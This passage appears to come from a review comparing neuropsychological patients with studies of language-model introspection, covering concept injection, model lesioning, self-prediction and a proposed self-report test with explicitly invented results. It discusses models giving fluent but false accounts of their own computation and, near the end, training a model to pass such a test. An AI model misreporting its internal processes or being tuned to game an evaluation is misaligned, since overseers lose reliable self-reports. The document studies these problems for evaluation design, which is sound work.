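Researchers can test a model both before and after compressing it. However, in the work by Izawa and colleagues, neither the original nor the compressed models could reliably report how many bits their weights had, so the researchers had a baseline for test scores but not for self-awareness.

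### Denials and claims that come from training

Clinicians have good reasons to believe that a patient who denies a paralysis is sincere. Some patients fall while trying to get out of bed, and the woman who recovered her awareness by watching a video became sadder as a result. Sincerity is a reasonable starting assumption, though an imperfect one. GY, for example, has an incentive to report that he doesn't see, because his fame depends on it.

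Post-training is another likely source of a model's "no", because it can make "no" the model's firm default answer. The model's "yes" may come from pre-training on text in which people describe their thoughts and feelings. In nearly all of that text, "I" refers to a human author, so learning to predict it requires information about the author's mind, not the model's own states. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* describes the resulting difficulty, which philosophers call the gaming problem. A model can pass a test that relies on its words by reproducing what a conscious person would say.

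So neither answer deserves as much trust as a patient's. If a model would deny an injected thought whether or not there was one, its denial is no evidence that it lacks the information. Likewise, its description of a rich inner life is no evidence of one if it would give that description whatever was happening inside it.

The word "confabulation" also means something different when applied to AI systems. P.S. seems to have believed that he chose the shovel to clean out the chicken shed. When Claude says that it added two numbers by carrying the one, "confabulation" can mean only that the account is fluent and false, because researchers have no established way to find out whether Claude believes it.

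### No cut between the layers

Surgery separated P.S.'s speaking hemisphere from most of the information about the snow scene. Nothing similar separates the layers of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, because they all add to the same running total:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ),

where hₗ is the total that enters layer l and fₗ is that layer's computation. Researchers call this total the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, information from an early layer usually remains available to later ones.

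Attention heads carry information forward from earlier tokens, so when Claude explained its addition, it could still use stored results from the tokens where it had done the sum. It still described the schoolbook method, probably because its training rewarded plausible explanations and never required it to use those results.

A transformer does have bottlenecks, but they are in different places from the one in a split brain.

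- Depth. An attention head in layer 20 can read only what the first 19 layers computed for earlier tokens. If a model works something out at layer 60 of 64, later tokens can use it only in the last few layers, which leaves little processing to turn it into an answer.
- The output token. The only way for a result from the last layer to reach the first layer is through the token the model writes. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that choice carries at most 17 bits, whereas the activations at one layer are thousands of numbers.
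- Averaging. Each attention head takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, which can blur several separate events into one.
- Format. A component responds only to certain patterns in the stream. Information can be there in a form that the components producing the answer don't use, as the experiments on the J-space suggest.

These bottlenecks should cause different failures than a severed connection would. For example, changes in a model's late layers should be harder for it to report than changes in its early layers, and Llama-3.1-8B lost the ability to locate injections made from about the middle layers onward. By contrast, P.S.'s difficulty depended on which side of the screen a picture was on.

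### Experience and the gap between probe and report

Missing experience is part of the definition of blindsight. Researchers can apply the definition to GY because they assume that he is conscious and sees normally in his good visual field. They compare his reports about the two fields, but Phillips still disputes whether the experience is missing.

Researchers don't know of any state in a model that involves experience, so they have nothing to compare an unreported state with. A phone's motion sensor registers a fall even if no message appears on the screen. Nobody concludes that the phone perceived the fall unconsciously, because nobody had reason to think it perceives anything consciously.

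When a probe finds a state that a model doesn't report, the model may experience nothing at all. If it does have experiences, the state might be part of them but something the model can't describe, or it might play no part in them. Closing the gap between probe and report doesn't show which of these is true. Ferrara closed it by training models to name an injected state, but the same training would have worked on a system that felt nothing.

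### Objections to calling it introspection

Some philosophers define introspection without mentioning experience. On what Comsa and Shanahan call a lightweight account, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. Zakharova makes three separate objections, arguing that even an accurate report of an internal state would not be enough for introspection.

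The first problem with the comparison is that introspection needs a subject who has a mental state and still exists to make a judgement about it. A fictional character's diary may read like introspection, but the character does not exist and so cannot introspect. The diary does at least have a real author, whereas a chatbot's replies may come from separate processing events in different data centres, with nothing like a person's psychological continuity.

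How much continuity a report needs is debatable. HM could not form lasting memories, but he could presumably still say that he had a headache. Within a conversation, a model can use the stored results of its earlier processing, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model could report a concept after the injection had ended only by using these results. This is far less continuity than a person has, but it might be enough for a report about something that happened a moment ago.

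Zakharova's second objection concerns mistakes about who is in a given state. Someone who sees a torn sleeve in a mirror and thinks "my sleeve is torn" may be looking at another person's sleeve, but someone who feels a headache can't be wrong in that way about who has it. Zakharova argues that models lack this immunity because they judge themselves from public text, which would support the same judgement about another system.

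Concept injection avoids the problem of public text, since the words are identical with and without the injection. But Lederman and Mahowald's results still support the objection, because an injected model was often just as likely to attribute an injection to a different model. It was responding to an internal change without reliably identifying that change as its own.

The third objection is that the lightweight account covers too much, because many systems monitor and regulate themselves but clearly don't introspect. This is a good reason not to call every successful self-report "introspection", but it doesn't count against studying self-access. Even a printer has a little self-access when it warns that its ink is low, and it is useful to ask whether the warning depends on the ink level, whatever we call the ability.

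### Information that a model has but may not use

DB's pointing showed that his brain contained information about the light and used it. A probe shows only that a model contains information. The probe has its own weights, so it can combine slight differences across thousands of activations, and nothing in the model may combine them in the same way. For instance, a probe may easily detect the rounding errors in a compressed model, but the model may have no process that responds to them as a sign of compression.

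To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change that information and check whether the model's behaviour changes too. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) found that this method can give different results from comparing a model's activations with brain recordings. Such comparisons often find the best match in the middle to late layers. But when they set weights to zero in five small models, damage more than about 70% of the way through the model had almost no effect on the language problems they measured.

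The opposite mistake is to assume that a part does nothing because the model works without it. In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues detected no problems after damaging any single layer, but problems appeared when they damaged several at once. The remaining layers had probably compensated. Whether damage shows also depends on the test. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models lost 40% of their layers and kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, while their predictions of ordinary text steadily worsened.

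### Opposite deficits without separate modules

Psychologists have often taken a double dissociation to show that the mind has separate modules, or specialised components. A network that could read only 40 words became a well-known counterexample.

In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) built the network to explain a reading disorder in which people may read "river" as "ocean" and usually find concrete words easier than abstract ones. It learned 20 concrete words and 20 abstract ones, in pairs such as "tart" and "tact". It computed a word's meaning from its letters, then its pronunciation from the meaning. Each meaning was a pattern of features, such as "soft" or "relates to money". Concrete words averaged 18.2 features, and abstract words averaged 4.7.

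The network used two pathways to produce a word's meaning. A direct pathway led from the letters to the features, and a clean-up pathway then pushed the rough pattern of features towards a meaning the network had learned. Every word used both, but concrete words engaged the clean-up pathway more strongly because they had more features, while abstract words relied more on the direct pathway.

The table compares the network with two patients, PW and CAV, whose scores come from Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. The network's scores are averages over 50 random lesions.

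| | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| Network with 20% of connections lost from the start of the direct pathway | 53% | 25% |
| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |
| Network with 70% of connections lost from features to clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

By the usual reasoning, patient PW had lost a module for abstract words and patient CAV one for concrete words. Damaging the network produced the same double dissociation, although neither of its pathways was dedicated to one kind of word.

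In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined individual lesions instead of averages. Damage to the direct pathway mostly impaired abstract words, but some random lesions to the same pathway impaired concrete words more, as Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) explain in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*. Two patients could therefore have opposite deficits after the same amount of damage to the same pathway.

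Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network, with one set of connections from letters to features and another among the features. They trained ten versions and damaged ten copies of each, for a total of 100 simulated patients. Damage to the first set of connections produced both kinds of deficit. Damage to the second set impaired only concrete words, so the network had developed some division of labour without being designed to.

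They counted any network that did worse on one kind of word as having a deficit for that kind, however small the difference. Among 100 networks, some will show the less common deficit by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes the apparent double dissociations in its own network mainly to such chance variation, and describes them as the tails of a bell curve. Suppose an injury affects two abilities equally on average, but the difference between a patient's two scores varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 100 patients, about two will score at least 20 points lower on the first ability than on the second, and about two will show the reverse. A researcher who published only those cases would seem to have found a double dissociation.

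Bullinaria defends part of the traditional view. In a small network, a single connection can be so important that it acts like a module, and removing it can produce a deficit in either direction. Bullinaria and Chater found that these double dissociations became single ones as they made their networks larger. Plaut and Shallice's network was small, with only ten units in each of its intermediate and clean-up layers. Bullinaria accepts that damaging the two pathways in that network has opposite effects, because they contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Bullinaria regards the remaining dispute as one about the word "module".

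A double dissociation supports the claim that two abilities depend to different degrees on different parts of a system. Chater concludes that double dissociations can't, in general, reliably reveal the structure of the mind, though particular cases can still count against particular theories, and sometimes even a single dissociation does.

The same limit applies to detecting and naming an injected concept. In Gemma3-27B, detection depends on the gates much more than naming does, but the two abilities may otherwise rely on many of the same parts of the model, as concrete and abstract words did in Plaut and Shallice's network.

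### Damaging language models to compare them with stroke patients

Several groups have recently damaged language models on purpose and compared their errors with those of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. These studies did not test whether a damaged model can detect that something is wrong, but they show how closely a model's errors can match a patient's.

Fridriksson and colleagues make the more ambitious comparison. They trained a statistical model to predict the location of brain damage from a person's errors, using records of people with aphasia after a stroke (214 for a picture-naming test and 184 for a sentence-completion test). They then gave the same tests to LLaVA-1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model, after adding random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. They used the statistical model to predict where a person who made the same errors as LLaVA would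 have brain damage, and compared that prediction with the real damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar to LLaVA's.

The prediction matched those five patients better than it matched randomly chosen ones in 67% of naming conditions and 68% of sentence conditions, where chance would give 50%. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences. Fridriksson and colleagues say the match does not imply a shared mechanism, but they take it as evidence that the model's errors are organised in a way that fits human language.

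The design can't support even that much. The link between errors and brain areas came entirely from patients, including the five used for comparison. Any error profile within the human range, even an invented one, should therefore tend to lead to brain areas where patients with similar errors have damage. The same problem affects the finding that errors of meaning pointed to one group of brain areas and errors of sound to another, because that difference was already in the patients' data. Running invented or scrambled error profiles through the same procedure would show how much the language model contributes.

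Roll and colleagues instead compared the symptoms directly. They damaged seven kinds of weight matrix at different depths and severities, and another model scored the resulting text for signs of aphasia. The table compares the results with 6,000 human texts, five sixths of them from people with aphasia. The model figures include some undamaged runs.

| Sign | Human texts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
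| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repeating the same thing | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The models repeated themselves partly because they were set to always choose the likeliest next token, so they could get stuck in a loop. But the signs also combined differently in models than in people. In a smaller set of texts scored by speech specialists, 33 pairs of signs tended to occur together in people, compared with three in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classic type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did.

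Earlier studies had reported that damaged models reproduce particular types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues found such resemblances when they looked for them, but the differences were much larger. They conclude that the types of aphasia depend heavily on how the human brain learns and processes language, so damage to another kind of language system need not produce them.

The two studies also differ on which layers matter. Early layers were the most important in Roll and colleagues' models but among the more robust in LLaVA. The models differ in size, and one study zeroed weights while the other added noise to them. Either kind of damage can put a model into states that never occurred in training, so its errors may reveal how it responds to the damage rather than what the damaged part normally does.

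### What a functional comparison needs

Patients and AI systems can still be compared by function. Neuropsychologists drew their theories as boxes and arrows long before anyone knew which neurons were responsible, and such a theory can apply to any system with the same pattern of successes and failures. The calculation that shows how a cautious observer can imitate blindsight uses only hits and false alarms, so it applies to Gemma as well as to GY, without any assumption about brains or experience.

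Models are also much better subjects than patients in some respects. A stroke destroys whatever the blocked artery supplied, and the brain then adapts, which GY's had decades to do. A researcher can damage one component of a model, test the model while its other weights stay fixed, then restore the component and start again. Roll and colleagues tested 2,528 lesions, and with so many, researchers can report the whole range of effects instead of relying on a few striking cases. This answers one of Plaut's main worries about evidence from patients.

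A model's failures have to match a patient's in detail for the comparison to hold, and even closely matching failures can have different causes. Fridriksson and colleagues point out that a person with aphasia who gives no answer is often still trying to find the word. When a heavily damaged model gives no answer, its whole process for producing text may have broken down. Giving the first sound of the word might help the person, but there is little reason to expect it to help the model.

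## How should a test of AI self-reports be built?

A test of self-reports needs a standard for reports to meet, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require a report to be accurate and partly caused by the state it describes. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too easy to meet. They count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a system's internal states than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

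### Can a model tell its own temperature?

The two groups disagree about a setting called the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of picking that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the token with the highest score, while at a high temperature it sometimes picks unlikely ones.

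Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love" and answered "high". They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer. They reject another case, in which a Gemini model wrote a poem and then claimed to have read it aloud several times while revising it. The model can't read aloud, so it was probably imitating how people describe their writing.

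Song and colleagues compare the temperature report to that of a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them while they slept, and correctly says they have a fever. The fever caused the reading, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

Song and colleagues then asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models given the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than guessing.

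Those reports were inaccurate, so they fail the easier standard too. The two standards lead to different conclusions only when a report is accurate. If a model judged its temperature correctly 90% of the time, and a second model did equally well by reading the same sentences, Comșa and Shanahan would call the first model's reports introspective, but Song and colleagues would not. The stricter standard is more useful for overseeing AI systems, because a developer gains nothing from asking a model about itself if any other reader could give the same answer.

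The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with a full copy of a model and unlimited computing power could work out anything about it. But the limit also makes privileged access depend on the outsider's tools, so a more efficient probe could end a model's advantage even if the model didn't change.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried to meet a standard of this kind. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own behaviour, such as the second character of its answer to a given prompt, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. They trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. Both models then had to predict Llama's behaviour on new tasks without writing out any reasoning. The researchers also ran the experiment with the two models' roles swapped.

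| Behaviour to predict | The model itself | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Whether a hint or challenge would sway Llama | 74.5% | 76.5% |

A difference in general ability can't explain the result, because each model predicted its own short answers better. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude, which changed its behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although they had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

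Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own answers. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might produce "Fuji" in its earlier layers and pick out the "u" in its later ones. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write. Singh and colleagues point out that simulation gives a model privileged access without second-order processing. The model only has to begin answering the question, and doesn't need to represent anything about itself.

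Results from other studies are mixed on whether models have an advantage in predicting themselves in more complicated cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how they would behave if a prompt were different, and each predicted itself no better than the other model did after training on the same data. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage when models predicted whether their own answers were correct. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 read records of other models' past behaviour and predicted those models better than they predicted themselves from the same records, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help predict that behaviour more than explanations by other models do, even stronger ones.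 Some of that advantage may come from reasoning that only the model itself could see, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had the advantage.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without special training. Their Introspect-Bench has 796 items in four tasks. A model predicts one word of its own reply, predicts its verdict on an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, picks which of several similar prompts produced a reply, and guesses a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself. Overall, models scored higher on tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks (p = 0.021).

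This is weaker evidence than Binder's, because the other models had no training on the model they were predicting. The secret-word task also adds little evidence. Every model scored above 90%, and two copies of a model share the same word associations, so one copy can decode the other's clues without knowing how it chose them. More interestingly, GPT-5.2's predictions of its reasoned verdicts matched those verdicts more closely than its immediate verdicts did. But being told to predict a careful verdict may simply make a model answer more carefully. Asking it to predict another model's verdict would test this.

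### Five questions about one change

Concept injection can separate detecting a change inside the model from identifying it, but self-prediction can't, because nothing inside the model has changed. Ferrara's framework is the nearest precedent for a test that separates the two. Ferrara asked five questions about each alteration and scored them separately, but two of them didn't work well. When the question was which layer had changed, models declined to name one in 967 of 1,184 trials. The other question was what the change had removed, and Ferrara could not score it because switching off part of a layer doesn't remove any named concept.

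A combined test could avoid both problems by asking about sentences and known concepts.

1. The model reads ten numbered sentences. On altered trials, researchers inject a concept at one of them and then stop. On sham trials they inject nothing.
2. The model writes a one-line summary of the sentences, which gives an outside observer something to read.
3. The researchers save the conversation with the model's stored results, and continue it separately for different questions. One continuation asks whether anything changed, how sure the model is and why it answered as it did. Another asks where the change was, and a third asks what it was.

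Asking each question in a separate continuation keeps a first answer of "no" from influencing the others, which can't be done with a patient. The injection has to stop before the questions begin because, as Ferrara notes, it could otherwise alter how the model processes them. The model should have to choose a sentence and a concept on every trial, even when it says that nothing changed, as Weiskrantz asked DB to guess.

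The choice of concepts can strongly affect the result. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B with 100 trials each. The model detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time and 63 never. A researcher who used only ten concepts, all from one of these groups, would get a badly misleading result. It is safer to draw 200 concepts at random and inject each one once.

| Question | Chance level | Main control | Error it prevents |
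|---|---|---|---|
| Did anything change? | Equal rates of yes on altered and sham trials | Sham trials, and unrelated factual questions under the same injection | Counting a habit of saying yes, or a push towards yes, as detection |
| How sure are you? | AUROC of 0.5 | Random changes that disturb the output equally | Treating a general loss of confidence as knowledge of this change |
| Which sentence? | 10% | Each position used equally often | Rewarding a favourite position |
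| Which of these ten concepts? | 10% | Wrong options from the same pool, and the same list on a sham trial | Rewarding a favourite guess |
| Why did you answer yes? | 50% | Trials where only the prompt is strange | Accepting a plausible story as the real reason |

The last question needs further trials with strange prompts, like Singh and colleagues' gaslight trials. When the model answers yes, it must say whether the text or an internal change in the model led to that answer. If strange-prompt trials and internal-change trials count equally, a model that always gives the same reason scores 50%. A score near 50% would show that the model's stated reason doesn't depend on the actual cause. A high score would not show privileged access, because anyone can read the strange prompt.

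An observer, such as an unaltered copy of the model, reads the same sentences and summary as the model and answers the same questions. Running a copy takes about as much compute as running the model itself, so it fits the standard set by Song and colleagues. Ferrara recommends also using a stronger model and a classifier trained on the visible text, and requiring the model to beat the best of the three.

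### Four invented results

The results below are invented to show how the answers would separate four models. Each model has 200 altered and 200 sham trials, and the reasons come from 200 more trials with strange prompts. The AUROC uses a single scale that combines each answer with its confidence, from a certain no to a certain yes.

| | A: present but unreported | B: detected but not identified | C: yes-bias | D: matched by the observer |
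|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes on altered trials | 4 | 120 | 180 | 120 |
| Yes on sham trials | 4 | 6 | 178 | 6 |
| d′ | 0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| AUROC with confidence | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Right sentence, of 200 | 120 | 110 | 21 | 110 |
| Right concept, of 200 | 23 | 24 | 19 | 90 |
| Right reason after a yes | Too few to score | 52% | 50% | 74% |
| Observer's d′ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Observer's right sentence, of 200 | 22 | 19 | 20 | 107 |

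Guessing would give 20 right sentences and 20 right concepts, and luck alone would usually produce between 12 and 28.

Model C reports the most alterations, so a test without sham trials would rank it first. But it answers yes on nearly every trial, including the sham trials, and its other answers are no better than guesses.

If researchers asked only whether something had changed, Model A would appear to have no self-access. But it finds the altered sentence six times as often as a guesser would, which the observer can't do. Caution about saying yes is a possible explanation for this gap, as it was for blindsight, so the researcher should work out what caution predicts. Suppose each of the ten sentences produces a signal, the signals vary along bell curves of equal width, and the model picks the sentence with the strongest one. Getting 60% right then requires the altered sentence's signal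 to average about 1.8 standard deviations above the others. If the model said yes whenever the strongest signal passed a threshold strict enough to give 2% false alarms, it would say yes on about 30 of the altered trials. Model A says yes on four, so caution can't easily explain the gap. Caution would be more plausible if the AUROC were 0.65 and the model hardly ever said yes, which is close to what Ferrara found in Qwen2.5-7B.

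Model B detects changes and locates them but can't name them. Before concluding that it lacks the information, researchers should check that it can choose the right concept from the same list when one of the sentences is visibly about that concept. The reasons it gives are also no better than chance, so its yes answers are good evidence that something unusual happened but don't show whether the cause was in the text or inside the model.

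Models B and D detect equally well, and a test without an observer could not show whether D needed any private information to do so. D may be noticing odd words in its own summary, much as Gemini judged its temperature from its sentence about elephants. Its detection would then meet Comșa and Shanahan's standard but not that of Song and colleagues. But the observer's success doesn't prove that D has no internal access, because D could have two sources of the same information. Ferrara describes a variant that removes the model's earlier output before the questions. If D's detection fell to chance without the summary, D had been relying on its own text, and if it stayed above chance, D had a second source that could not be detected while the summary was present.

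The researchers could also use these results to calculate meta-d′, but only for a model that gives enough of both right and wrong answers. Even d′ is imprecise at this scale. For B, the 95% interval is about 1.7 to 2.5, which rules out guessing but is too wide to rank models with similar scores. With 32 items, Ferrara expected an interval about 1.2 units wide.

### Cost and access to the model

The full test needs 200 trials of each of four kinds: altered, sham, randomly disturbed and strange prompt. Each trial has three continuations for the main questions and one for an unrelated question, which makes 3,200 short conversations for each model, not counting the observer's answers. Researchers also have to find a layer and strength at which the injection works, and trying 15 combinations in full would take 48,000 conversations. They should use different concepts for this search than for the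 final test, because otherwise the best combination will look good partly by luck.

This is affordable for small models. Ferrara took more than 78,000 measurements and chose models that could each run on a single processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. Very large models need many processors at once, so the same number of trials costs far more.

Unreadable answers can bias the results because altered models produce more of them. In Ferrara's largest test, dropping these answers gave a d′ of 0.004, whereas counting them as no evidence of a change gave −0.12. For the smallest model, which rarely gave a readable answer, the second method produced an apparent d′ of 0.83 from reports that hardly varied. Researchers should choose a scoring rule before they see the results and report how many answers were unreadable in each kind of trial.

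These tests can't be run through an ordinary chat window because researchers need access to a model's activations to make a known change, to confirm that a sham trial changed nothing and to match the effect of a random disturbance. Outsiders can still run self-prediction tests on closed models, as Binder and colleagues did with GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A developer could go further by letting outsiders submit injections and receive the model's answers without giving them the weights.

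Even with full access, the test measures reports of changes that researchers impose, but developers usually care about states that arise on their own. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives some reason to expect the results to carry over. It found that attention heads involved in reporting injected changes also help models report naturally occurring signals, although the transfer was only moderate.

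### How training could spoil the test

A developer could train a model to pass the test. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) used training to raise Qwen2.5-32B's detection of new concepts from 7.9% to 95.5%, and the model correctly named 71.2% of them. Such a model could do very well on the combined test's questions about whether something changed and what it was.

A trained Gemma 2 9B detected at least 89% of vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as its training vectors, but only 0% to 9% of vectors made by methods that gave quite different directions. Testing with new concepts is therefore not enough to reveal that a skill is narrow, and the test also needs kinds of alteration that the developer has never used in training.

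The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. Injections that pushed it towards wrong answers succeeded more often after training, even though it had become much better at detecting injections. Weakening the added weights by a tenth kept detection at 100% but raised the mathematics score only to 33.2%.

A trained copy is still useful for checking that the test works, as in Ferrara's experiments. The model being tested should take the test before any such training, and the developer should keep the questions and answers out of its training data. Even a description of the test could change the results, since a document about introspection made Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model report injections more often.
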